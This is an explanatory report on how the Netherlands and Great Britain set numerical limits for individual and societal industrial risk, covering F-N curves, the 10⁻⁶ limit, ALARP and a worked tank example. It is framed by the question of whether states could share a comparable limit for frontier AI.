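# National numerical limits for industrial risk, and whether states could share one for frontier AI

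## How a tolerable risk is expressed as a number

Chemical works, fuel depots, nuclear reactors and dams can kill people who live nearby and have little say in how they are run. No precaution removes this risk entirely, so governments have to decide how much of it to tolerate, and some have expressed their answer as a number. The Netherlands sets a limit of one in a million a year on the chance that an accident at a hazardous plant kills any given person living nearby. Other governments use such numbers only as guides, and some have preferred to base their decisions on selected accident scenarios. Most of these numbers date from the last third of the twentieth century, when engineers began to estimate the frequency of accidents that had never happened.

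Researchers have since asked whether a similar figure could cap the probability of a catastrophe caused by frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a figure would be of little use unless several states shared it, and states have disagreed for decades about limits even for familiar hazards such as chlorine tanks. Part of the disagreement is about what the number should measure.

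### The risk to one person

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given hazard kills a person at a given place. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the yearly probability of an accident by the probability that the person dies if it happens. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter on judging risks to life, gives this as the basic formula.

An invented plant shows the arithmetic. It has one tank of toxic gas, and 100 people live in a village nearby. The tank fails catastrophically with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, which means once in 100,000 years on average. One time in ten the wind blows towards the village, and each resident then dies with probability 0.4. With any other wind the gas drifts over empty fields and kills nobody. The individual risk of each villager is therefore

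10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year,

or one chance in 2.5 million each year.

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive explained its thinking to the general public, compares a risk of one in a million to the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar, which holds about a million grains. It puts the yearly risk of death at one in ten million for lightning and roughly one in 10,000 for traffic accidents. TU Delft estimates that a person exposed to an extra risk of death of 10⁻⁶ every year loses about one day of life expectancy.

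The villagers go to work, go on holiday and shut their windows, which lowers their real risk. Regulators who plan land use around hazardous plants commonly ignore this and calculate the risk to an imaginary person who stands at one spot day and night without shelter. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* calls this location-based risk. Because this risk doesn't depend on whether anyone lives there, an analyst can draw it on a map as contour lines around the plant, and a planner can refuse to allow houses inside a given contour.

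### The risk of killing many people at once

Suppose the village grows from 100 people to 1,000. Each resident's individual risk is still 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, because neither the tank nor the wind has changed. But an accident would now kill about 400 people instead of 40. Societal risk, the yearly probability of accidents that kill many people at once, captures this difference.

The usual way to show it is an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. For the invented plant at its original size the graph is very simple. The deadly event is a tank failure with the wind in the wrong direction, which has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ a year, and it kills 100 × 0.4 = 40 people. So the plant has one F-N point: 40 deaths at 10⁻⁶ a year. The curve runs level at 10⁻⁶ from one death to 40 and then drops to nothing. (Forty is an average. If each villager's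 fate were independent of the others', the toll would usually fall between 30 and 50. If the whole village breathed much the same concentration of gas, it could vary far more.)

Real plants can fail in many ways, and each adds a step to the curve. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency gives an example in which the worst accident kills about 400 people at a frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year and the next worst kills about 200 at 3 × 10⁻⁹. An accident that kills 400 also kills at least 200, so the curve is at 10⁻⁹ for 400 deaths and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for 200. It keeps rising to the left as smaller, more likely accidents are added. Both axes are logarithmic so that the wide range of values fits on the page.

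A plant can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. The Health and Safety Executive describes a supermarket on a site where a permanent resident would run a risk of one in 100,000 a year. Each shopper is there for perhaps an hour a week, so the individual risk is very small, but the shop is full of people all day and a major accident could kill many of them. The opposite case is an isolated farmhouse beside a plant's fence. The family may run a risk that no regulator would allow, while the F-N curve stops at four or five deaths because no one else lives nearby.

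This is why several countries use both measures. A limit on individual risk keeps houses out of the zone closest to the plant, while a criterion for societal risk mainly covers the area beyond it, where each person's risk is low but a large gas cloud could still reach a crowd. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, applies its societal criterion only to accidents with ten or more deaths and relies on individual limits for smaller ones, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency.

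The average number of deaths expected per year may be a simpler measure, but it does not show how many people die at once. For the invented plant, the average is 40 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00004 deaths a year. A plant that killed one person every 25,000 years would have the same average, yet most people would not regard the two plants as equivalent. The average also rises as a product becomes more common. In an example from TU Delft, a car has a technical fault that kills somebody with a probability of 10⁻⁵ a year per car. A thousand such cars cause 0.01 deaths a year, while ten million cause 100, which may well raise a public outcry although the risk per car is unchanged. But those hundred people die one at a time, so on an F-N curve they would all appear at the far left, among the accidents with the fewest deaths.

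### Farmer's curve and the slope of a limit line

An F-N curve is an analyst's estimate of how often accidents happen at a plant. To judge the plant, a regulator decides how often accidents may happen, draws that limit as a second line on the same graph, and checks whether the curve stays below it. The two lines look alike, and in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell warn against confusing them.

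The idea of such a line goes back to F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert. Reactor regulators in the 1960s chose a set of accidents that a design had to withstand, and Farmer thought the choice arbitrary. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that in 1967 he proposed considering a whole spectrum of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. He measured the consequences by the release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that escapes from damaged reactors, and drew a curve that set the largest tolerable probability for each size of release. He believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve to lower the tolerable probability of the largest releases further. Engineers in the United States soon took up the approach, and one, Ian Wall at General Electric, used it in a method for choosing reactor sites.

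Besides using different units, Farmer's curve set a bound on each accident sequence separately, whereas an F-N curve adds the sequences up. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) sort limit lines by this feature. An analyst who splits one sequence into ten narrower ones, each a tenth as likely, can bring all ten below a Farmer-type line without changing the reactor, but splitting does not change a cumulative curve. Farmer's line also did not directly give anyone's individual risk. Beattie (1975) calculated that separately, in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, for the most exposed person near a reactor that just met the line.

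A straight F-N limit line has the form F = C/N^α. The constant C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α says how steeply the line falls on the logarithmic graph. Engineers speak of a slope of −1 when α is 1 and of −2 when α is 2. Some lines also have a cut-off, a number of deaths beyond which no frequency is tolerable. With C set at 0.01, the two common slopes give these ceilings:

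| Deaths, N or more | Highest frequency a year, slope −1 | Highest frequency a year, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on the line, so one accident with 100 deaths counts the same as 100 accidents with one death each. With a slope of −2, such an accident must be a hundred times as rare, because the regulator has chosen to be stricter about large accidents. Specialists call the first line risk-neutral and the second risk-averse.

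A slope of −2 is much stricter than a slope of −1. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the consulting engineer Høj expresses the difference in money, starting from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. Under a slope of −2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people is valued at 700 million francs, for a total of 70 billion. Under a slope of −1, the total is 0.7 billion. Høj doubts that the indirect damage of a large accident is of that order and would rather see regulators estimate the damage itself. That seems right if indirect damage is the only reason for the steep slope, but regulators may also want a margin because analysts know least about the frequencies of the very largest accidents.

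A more basic objection, which applies at any slope, is that whether a curve passes depends only on its worst point relative to the line. Suppose the line is 0.01/N, which has a slope of −1. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year touches the line and causes 0.01 deaths a year on average. A plant whose curve follows the line from one death to 1,000 also just passes, but it causes about 0.075 deaths a year on average, seven and a half times as many.

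*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) adds a proof, from a 1997 article by Andrew Evans and N. Q. Verlander, that the verdicts can contradict one another. The proof uses the line 1/N. One system has accidents that each kill 10 people, at a frequency of 0.1 a year, and another has accidents that each kill 100 people, at 0.01 a year. Both lie exactly on the line, so each is only just tolerable. If a regulator treats them as one system and doubles the allowance to 2/N, the pair should also be only just tolerable. But the combined curve reaches at most 55% of the new line, so the same risk is now judged comfortably tolerable.

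Evans and Verlander would replace the F-N line with a rule that minimises average harm. Their example is sound, but under their rule somebody still has to decide how much worse 100 deaths together are than 100 deaths apart, which the slope of the line was meant to settle. The example does show that an F-N line means little until the regulator says whether it applies to a tank, a site or a whole industry. The Health and Safety Executive faced this problem with reactors, because any plant in a national programme could have the accident and the risk that matters to the country is the combined risk from all of them. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences started from the national total and divided it among the sites. In the version that TU Delft sets out, doubling the number of sites halves the constant C for each.

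### Limits, goals and the duty to go further

The same figure can have different legal effects, depending on whether it is a limit or a goal. An operator may not exceed a risk limit, and one that does can be refused permission or face enforcement. A regulator aims at a risk goal or compares results with it, and an operator that misses it has not broken a rule by doing so. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency describes the Dutch decree of 2004 as using 10⁻⁶ a year both as a limit for homes, schools and hospitals and as a goal for places such as small shops and scattered houses, where the authorities may accept a higher risk under certain conditions.

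Neither kind of number determines what an operator must do once the risk is below it. British law adds a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive rejects risks that are too great and requires no further reduction of risks that are already very small. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk, taking account of what further reductions would cost. This scheme therefore needs an upper and a lower number. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) reports a pair that oil companies have used on the Norwegian continental shelf. The yearly risk to the most exposed outsider may not exceed 10⁻⁵, and the objective is 10⁻⁷. For societal risk, the companies' limit was the line 0.01/N, with an objective a hundred times lower.

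This distinction is easy to miss in international comparisons, because tables of national figures seldom show which ones are binding. In the nuclear industry, Knochenhauer and colleagues found everything from mandatory requirements to informal targets that plant operators had set for themselves. Some countries used the same frequency as a limit for new reactors and an objective for old ones. The figures mostly served as guidance. If a plant missed one, people looked for the reason and a way to fix it, and the regulator took no formal action.

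One reason for this caution is the quality of the estimates. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency notes that teams of analysts can reach results that differ by a factor of 100 because they take their failure frequencies from different sources. For the invented plant, that could mean a villager's risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷ from one team and 4 × 10⁻⁵ from another. Regulators generally compare the best estimate with the criterion and do not ask for proof that the true value lies below it. Knochenhauer and colleagues observe that the calculated risk of a reactor also tends to rise over the years as analysts include more kinds of accident and model them in more detail, so a reactor can come to exceed the criterion without any change to the reactor itself.

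## The Netherlands: a legal limit of one in a million a year

A Dutch municipality may not exceed the limit on individual risk in exchange for jobs or other benefits. If the calculated risk at the site of a planned school is above one in a million a year, either the plant must become safer or the school must go somewhere else. Dutch governments took about fifteen years to make the limit binding in this way. They never did the same for their criterion for group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk.

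### From dikes to filling stations

The Dutch first set tolerable frequencies for high water. On the night of 31 January 1953 a storm breached the dikes in the south-west in about 150 places, and 1,835 people died. The government appointed the Delta Committee to plan better defences. In *How safe is safe enough?*, a Delft thesis on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) credits the committee with the first flood standards that stated how often the water might rise above the level a dike had to withstand. Van Dantzig, a member of the committee, derived the figures by minimising the sum of the cost of the dikes and the expected loss from future floods. The committee openly accepted that a flood could still happen.

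Industrial safety officials were slower to think this way. Van den Brink (2007), in *Gevaarlijke stoffen*, a study of dangerous substances for the government's scientific council, explains that they used to look mainly at how much damage an accident could do. Then drivers began to use liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) as a car fuel. Several ministries each dealt with part of the problem, and the debate about LPG showed how poorly their policies fitted together. During the 1980s officials paid more attention to how likely an accident was, and the research organisation TNO helped collect the figures. They also began to speak of residual risk, the risk that remains after suitable precautions and that people have to accept.

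In 1989 the environment ministry brought these ideas together in a policy paper, *Omgaan met risico's* ("Dealing with risks"), which set norms for the whole field.

### Why one in a million

The usual justification for 10⁻⁶ is that it is 1% of the yearly death rate of the healthiest age group, which is about 10⁻⁴. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency gives a similar figure, slightly under 10⁻⁴, for girls aged six to twelve, the group with the lowest average mortality. A plant at the limit therefore adds about 1% to the healthiest group's yearly risk of death, and a smaller percentage to everyone else's.

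This makes the number easier to judge, but it does not explain why the share should be 1% and not 5%. Jongejan also recounts an older history, in which two cancer researchers in the United States needed a figure for a negligible risk and proposed one stricter than 10⁻⁶. American regulators settled on 10⁻⁶, and the number spread through health and safety rules there and then abroad. The Dutch quite possibly had the number first and found the argument from death rates afterwards.

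TU Delft derives the limit in a third way, starting from the yearly risk that young men run in traffic, again 10⁻⁴. It multiplies this by a policy factor that reflects how freely people take a risk and how much they benefit from it. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing and 0.01 for a factory or LPG station, whose neighbours did not choose the risk and get no benefit from it. With a factor of 0.01, the result is the Dutch limit of 10⁻⁶. But 0.01 looks chosen to reproduce the limit, so the calculation is weak independent support for it.

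According to Jongejan, the government also compared the benefits of stricter criteria with the costs, most of which would fall on the state, and set aside a special budget to resolve existing conflicts between plants and buildings. He infers that the criteria are at least roughly proportionate, though he calls the evidence circumstantial.

Van den Brink found hardly any discussion of why the norm covers only deaths, and suspects the reasons were practical. The norm excludes injuries, economic damage and deaths among the plant's own workers. In *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), the Health Council of the Netherlands had advised against letting the people who calculate the risk choose the measure on their own. It said they should consult the official who has to make the decision, who should represent the preferences of everyone involved.

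### The group-risk line

The Dutch use the line F = 10⁻³/N² for group risk. Accidents with 10 or more deaths may happen at most once in 100,000 years, those with 100 or more once in 10 million years, and those with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. The line is risk-averse, with a slope of −2.

The invented plant from the previous section meets one criterion and fails the other. Each villager runs a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is within the individual limit. But an accident that kills 40 people has a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, and the line at 40 deaths is 10⁻³/40², or about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so the plant exceeds it by a factor of 1.6. If the village grows to 1,000 people, the same accident kills 400, the line drops to about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and the plant exceeds it by a factor of 160 while still meeting the individual limit.

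Officials drew up the limit for LPG stations, which are all much alike, and the government then extended it to every large hazardous site, including refineries. A former senior official told Jongejan that this was because politicians did not think they could defend a looser limit for other sites once filling stations had a strict one.

TU Delft shows that the same line also follows from a national total, with the formula

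C = (100β / (k√n))²,

where β is the policy factor for voluntariness, n is the number of sites and k sets the extra weight given to large accidents. With β = 0.03, n = 1,000 and k = 3, C comes to 10⁻³. The factor for factories was 0.01 in the calculation of individual risk and is 0.03 here, so this derivation too may be a fit to a line that already existed.

Because municipalities needed something simpler than a formula, the national institute for public health and the environment, RIVM, supplied a table for LPG filling stations. In RIVM's *Stappenplan GR berekening LPG tankstations* (2008), a station that sells less than 500 cubic metres a year has its 10⁻⁶ contour 45 metres from the filling point, and an accident can affect people up to 150 metres away. Between those distances, the average density may be at most 14 people per hectare, or about 90 people in total. For a station that sells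 between 500 and 1,000 cubic metres, the maximum is 9 per hectare.

The group-risk line lost its status as a norm because of its purpose, which Van den Brink describes as preventing the social disruption that follows a disaster. The individual limit, by contrast, protects a person. Whether a small chance of disruption is worth accepting depends on the activity's benefits, the alternatives, and local matters such as the type of buildings and the capacity of the emergency services. A binding line would have taken these questions away from the local authority and settled them with a number made for filling stations. The line therefore became an orientation value, which this report calls a risk goal. An authority may allow a plant to exceed it but must give its reasons. TU Delft notes that even when a plant stays below the line, the authority must explain why it accepts the risk.

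### Enschede and the decree of 2004

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede, in the east of the country, and destroyed the residential district around it. Van den Brink counts 23 dead and Jongejan 22. Many people were outraged to learn that such a business was in the middle of a neighbourhood. Dutch cities had suffered similar explosions before. In 1654 a gunpowder store blew up in the centre of Delft and killed about 1,500 people. After a ship full of gunpowder exploded in Leiden in 1807, Louis Napoleon, who then ruled the country, issued a decree on where hazardous businesses could operate.

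The official inquiry into Enschede, the Oosting committee, looked beyond fireworks. According to Van den Brink's summary, it criticised planners for taking too little account of safety around plants, and it also criticised unclear rules and responsibilities and inadequate supervision and enforcement. None of these criticisms was an objection to the 10⁻⁶ limit, and fireworks had separate rules anyway. The cabinet accepted the conclusions and put the environment ministry in charge of coordination. A draft decree appeared in the official gazette in February 2002, and the final External Safety Decree followed in 2004.

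The text in Staatsblad (2004), the official journal for laws and decrees, uses the term "limit value" only for individual risk. The limit binds public authorities. A municipality must refuse a building plan, and a licensing authority must refuse a change to a plant, if it would put houses, schools or hospitals inside the 10⁻⁶ contour. Houses count only where there are more than two per hectare. For less vulnerable buildings, such as small offices, TU Delft lists a looser rule in existing situations, which allowed a risk of up to 10⁻⁵ but required the authorities to work towards 10⁻⁶.

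The decree caused little political argument about the number. Van den Brink attributes this partly to authorities already using it, so that the decree mostly turned practice into law. Some parties did think 10⁻⁶ too strict. Ale, a Delft risk researcher, reports in *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005) that the resulting land use was surprisingly close to Britain's, although British law works very differently.

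Under a binding limit, if two teams' risk estimates can differ by a factor of 100, the choice of consultant could decide whether houses are built. The Dutch government therefore prescribed the method. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, Dutch officials thought it more important for results to be comparable than correct in absolute terms. The government published standard failure rates, and since January 2008 operators have had to use the program SAFETI-NL. But the standard rates don't reflect what an individual site does. A company that installs extra safety equipment gets the same calculated risk as one that does not, and so has less reason to install it.

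Dutch companies are also supposed to keep risk as low as reasonably achievable, but according to Jongejan, few reduce it below the limit. When a plant becomes safer, its contour shrinks, the municipality allows houses closer to the fence, and the company gets neighbours who complain about noise and smoke. In 2005, for example, the LPG industry agreed to put a heat-resistant coating on its tanker lorries. The contours around filling stations shrank, and some municipalities gained building land without paying for it.

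### What a planning authority has to do now

The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, replaced the decree and changed the treatment of group risk but kept the individual limit. According to NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, a guide from the Dutch public safety institute, 10⁻⁶ is a limit for vulnerable buildings and for a new class of very vulnerable ones, such as hospitals, care homes and primary schools, whose users cannot get themselves to safety. For less vulnerable buildings it is a "standard value". According to OFGV's *Omgevingsveiligheid*, a brochure from a regional environment agency, a municipality may allow such a building inside the contour of a transport route only for weighty reasons.

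The law no longer prescribes the F-N curve. Each hazardous activity now has one or more attention areas, the zones in which people indoors may die in an accident unless somebody takes extra measures. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet on externe veiligheid* (2020) gives their boundaries:

| Attention area | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| Fire | Where heat radiation falls to 10 kW/m² |
| Explosion | Where heat from a bursting tank of liquefied gas falls to 35 kW/m², or the pressure wave of another explosion to 10 kPa |
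| Toxic cloud | Where the concentration is no longer lethal to people inside a building; at most 1,500 metres for building plans |

These boundaries depend on what an accident would do, not on how often it might happen. Some parties wanted frequency to count again. In April 2023, officials at the infrastructure ministry advised the state secretary against a proposal to cut off every type of attention area at the contour where individual risk falls to 10⁻⁸ (Ministerie van IenW, 2023).

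Attention areas apply automatically, so a municipality does not have to designate them, according to *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan* from IPLO, the government's information service on the Act. When the municipality draws up its land-use plan, it must keep vulnerable buildings outside the 10⁻⁶ contour and take account of the attention areas. It can largely choose how to protect people in the attention areas, as a local policy in the municipal gazette shows (Gemeenteblad, 2024).

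An applicant for a plant's permit has to describe the accidents that could happen and supply the attention areas and the distances to the 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ contours. The authority that decides on the permit must also consider the yearly probability that an accident kills ten or more people, and whether the medical services could cope. It may ask for a full group-risk calculation or rely on the attention areas. It must consult the safety region, the regional body that runs the fire service.

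A municipality can avoid most of these requirements by designating a risk area and putting hazardous activities together inside it. The 10⁻⁶ limit then applies at the edge of the area, and the municipality does not need to consider group risk inside it.

### Floods, earthquakes and an airport

The Dutch tolerate ten times as much individual risk from floods as from chemical plants. In 2014 the government proposed 10⁻⁵ a year as the basic level of safety for people behind the dikes. To turn this into a standard for a dike, TU Delft assumes that a flood kills one in ten of the people it reaches. The yearly probability of a flood may then be at most 10⁻⁵/0.1, or 10⁻⁴. The standard can be stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage. New standards of this kind took effect in 2017, and the current decree, which IPLO reproduces, sets a maximum yearly probability of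 failure for each section of dike.

TU Delft explains the factor of ten by the benefit people get from living in a prosperous delta. Jongejan instead contrasts a factory, which imposes a risk on its neighbours, with a dike, which the state provides as protection against the sea. He also notes that the cost-benefit calculations for dikes count every death equally, while the industrial line gives large accidents extra weight. The same Dutch resident can therefore be covered by two policies that differ on whether 100 deaths at once are worse than 100 separate deaths.

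In the northern province of Groningen, decades of gas extraction set off earthquakes that damaged thousands of houses. The risk came from an industry and residents had not chosen it, but an advisory committee under Wim Meijdam recommended a limit of 10⁻⁵ in 2015, and the cabinet adopted it. In practice, the situation was closer to that of the dikes. Planners can usually keep new houses away from a tank, but the people of Groningen already lived on top of the gas field, and the main remedies were to pump less gas or strengthen buildings one by one. A limit of 10⁻⁶ would have added many more houses to the list for strengthening.

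Transport of dangerous goods kept the individual limit but got a different group-risk line, 10⁻²/N² per kilometre of route. The individual limit suits transport poorly, because the calculation assumes that a person is constantly exposed, while a lorry passes in seconds. Here too, the state could remove a hazard instead of keeping people at a distance from it. Jongejan reports that in 2006 it paid the chemical company Akzo Nobel 65 million euros to move its chlorine production, which ended the regular chlorine trains.

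Specialists have argued most about Schiphol, the national airport near Amsterdam, where an attempt to apply the industrial group-risk line failed. In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, Schaerlaekens (2025), a Flemish government official, disagrees with the Delft engineer Vrijling and his colleagues, who had assumed that the line applied and concluded that the airport exceeded it. When the Dutch government decided that the criteria for plants did not cover Schiphol, Vrijling and his colleagues treated this as a new policy and were surprised that economic importance could justify a higher tolerable risk.

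Schaerlaekens replies that a larger activity naturally has a larger group risk, just as a larger ferry can lose more passengers, and that whether a risk is tolerable depends on the activity's benefits and the alternatives. He is right that a line drawn up for filling stations was poorly suited to judging an airport. Still, the rules for plants already allowed an authority to exceed the line and defend its decision on economic grounds. By declaring the line inapplicable, the government avoided having to make that defence.

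### Equal treatment and its limits

The dispute over Schiphol reflects a more general criticism of any uniform number. Schaerlaekens takes it from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues, who argued in 1981 that people accept an option, with its benefits and drawbacks, because the other options are worse, and never accept a risk by itself. On this view the 10⁻⁶ limit is strict because keeping homes at a distance costs little, and a slightly higher risk is not intolerable. The Dutch rules for scattered houses support this reading. They allow a farmhouse inside a contour where they prohibit a housing estate, although nobody suggests that the farmer's life is worth less than the lives of people on the estate.

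The usual reply is that a uniform limit treats people equally. The Danish agency says that every person is entitled to the same level of protection against unwanted risks, and that a resident should not run a higher risk because the plant next door is profitable. Schaerlaekens himself accepts part of this. He thinks it sensible to use one criterion for all companies that handle large quantities of dangerous substances, because that makes decisions predictable and comparable. He compares it to a speed limit, which applies to racing drivers too.

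Jongejan proposes separating the two measures. A limit on individual risk is about fairness, so it should be the same for everyone. A criterion for group risk is about how much safety society gets for its money, which varies from a filling station to a refinery, so the criterion should vary too. This seems the better position, and the law is partly consistent with it, since it binds authorities to the individual limit and gives them discretion over group risk. But the position does not explain the 10⁻⁵ limit in Groningen, where residents got a weaker limit for a risk they had not chosen.

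The limit also doesn't guarantee equal protection around the plants themselves. Van den Brink points out that the rules start from the source of the risk rather than the person exposed to it. NIPV explains that under the current Act, the calculation adds up the risks from all of a company's installations only at the largest sites, those covered by the European Seveso directive on major accidents. Elsewhere it treats each activity or installation separately. A family living near two unrelated businesses, each with a risk of 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ at their front door, faces a total risk of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, even though neither business exceeds the limit.

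## Great Britain: tolerable risk and the duty to reduce it further

A British company can meet every published risk figure and still break the law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces safety law in most workplaces, has published figures for which risks it considers too high and which it considers low enough to leave alone, but these are policy, and the statute contains no probability. The statute requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far too much for what it gains, a duty engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A court spelled out that duty in 1949, almost forty years before HSE published its figures.

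### A road in a coal mine

In Edwards v National Coal Board, part of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides secure. Lord Justice Asquith, whom HSE quotes in its guidance for inspectors, said the risk must be weighed against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The mine owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

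The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made this a general duty. Employers must protect their workers, and anyone else their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE treats that phrase and ALARP as the same test, although lawyers must use the Act's wording in court.

Parliament did not say which costs and risks to weigh, so HSE has told its inspectors how it interprets the law. A company may count the cost of installing and running a safety measure, including lost production, but must subtract whatever the measure saves it. It may not argue that it can't afford a measure, because HSE wants the same standard for rich and poor firms. If several options pass the test, the company has to take the one that leaves the least risk, even when another is much cheaper and only slightly less safe. If a measure moves a hazard from one group to another, as when a fan blows fumes from a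 workshop into the street, the added risk to passers-by counts against it.

Inspectors rarely do this weighing themselves. HSE says that they probably make most of their judgements by comparing what a company does with "relevant good practice", such as an official code for guarding a type of machine. Whoever wrote the code has already considered risk and cost. Explicit calculation matters mainly where no code covers the whole problem, typically at large hazardous sites. New technology can make a precaution reasonably practicable when it was not before. An old plant may also lawfully run a higher risk than a new one, because adding equipment later costs more.

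### Sizewell B and the three regions

The judges in Edwards did not say whether some risks are so great that no cost can excuse them, or when a risk becomes too small to bother with. Sir Frank Layfield faced both questions when he chaired the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. His 1987 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power stations, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a government-commissioned study. HSE responded in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* and revised it in 1992. In 2001 it extended the scheme to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

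The scheme has three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Those in the middle are tolerable if the company has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Those at the bottom are broadly acceptable, and regulators do not normally press for further reductions. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that people are willing to live with a risk for some benefit, as long as somebody keeps it under control, not that they consider it negligible.

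| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

HSE based the upper figures on experience. It judged that one in 1,000 was about the most that sizeable groups of workers ordinarily accepted, and it set the figure for the public ten times lower because neighbours have the risk imposed on them. It justified one in a million by comparing it with the yearly risk of death from all causes, which is about one in 100 averaged over a lifetime.

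Britain and the Netherlands both use the figure of one in a million, but they judge it against different yardsticks. The Dutch yardstick, the death rate of the healthiest age group, is a hundred times lower than the British one. The Dutch also treat one in a million as a limit, whereas in Britain it is the level below which inspectors take little interest, and the upper limit for the public is a hundred times higher. A table that listed "one in a million" for both countries would therefore be accurate but quite misleading.

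HSE proposed a single limit for accidents that kill many people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The Dutch group-risk line at 50 deaths is 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, 500 times lower, although that line is only a goal.

The British criterion is a single point, so it does not set the slope of a limit line. A line through it with a slope of −1 is 0.01/N, the limit that oil companies have used on the Norwegian continental shelf, and it allows accidents with 1,000 or more deaths at a frequency of up to 10⁻⁵ a year. With a slope of −2, that frequency would be twenty times lower. HSE accounts for the aversion to large accidents separately, by telling inspectors to consider societal risk when they decide whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, on the ground that society minds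 one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. No court has ruled on whether this approach is right.

### Testing a safety measure

Suppose the more pessimistic team of analysts is right about the invented plant from the first section, and its tank fails once in 1,000 years, not once in 100,000. Each of the 100 villagers then faces a risk of 10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and an accident that kills 40 people has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. Dutch law would keep new houses away from such a plant. In Britain both figures are in the tolerable region, so the company has to look for further reductions.

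The company considers a monitoring system that would detect corrosion in the tank and halve the frequency of failure. The system would cost £300,000 over its 25-year life. To compare this cost with the benefit, the company needs a value for preventing one death, and this example uses a round figure of £2 million.

- Expected deaths without the system: 40 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.004 a year.
- Deaths prevented by halving that: 0.002 a year, or 0.05 over 25 years.
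- Value of the deaths prevented: 0.05 × £2 million = £100,000.
- Cost divided by benefit: £300,000 / £100,000 = 3.

The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it costs three times as much as it is worth. Under the Edwards test, the company must adopt it anyway unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE calls the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate the proportion factor, and declines to give a formula for it. It says that the factor must be more than one and should rise with the risk, though it concedes that no authoritative judgment supports the second point.

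The Taskforce reports that the nuclear industry has filled the gap with a factor of 10 at the upper boundary and 1 at the lower. On that scale, a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁵ at the invented plant would have a factor of about 4.5 if the factor rises linearly with the risk, or about 8 if it rises with the logarithm of the risk. The company would have to buy the system in either case, but it could refuse if the price were £1 million.

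The company's own savings strengthen the case for the system. If each tank failure would also cost the company £10 million in damage and lost production, the system saves 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 25 × £10 million = £125,000, and its net cost falls to £175,000.

If the optimistic team is right, the villagers' risk is 100 times lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is broadly acceptable. The value of the deaths prevented is also 100 times lower, at £1,000, and nobody would ask for the system. The British duty is therefore as sensitive to the estimated failure rate as the Dutch limit is. But the Dutch government prescribes that rate, whereas a British company has to defend its own estimate, so it can get credit for a tank that it maintains unusually well.

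### Levels and objectives for nuclear sites

HSE regulated nuclear sites until April 2014, when the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) became a separate body under the Energy Act 2013. ONR's inspectors use a manual called the Safety Assessment Principles to judge a site's safety case, the operator's documented argument that its plant is safe. The 2014 edition has nine numerical targets. Each has a basic safety level and a basic safety objective, which correspond to the upper and lower boundaries of HSE's scheme.

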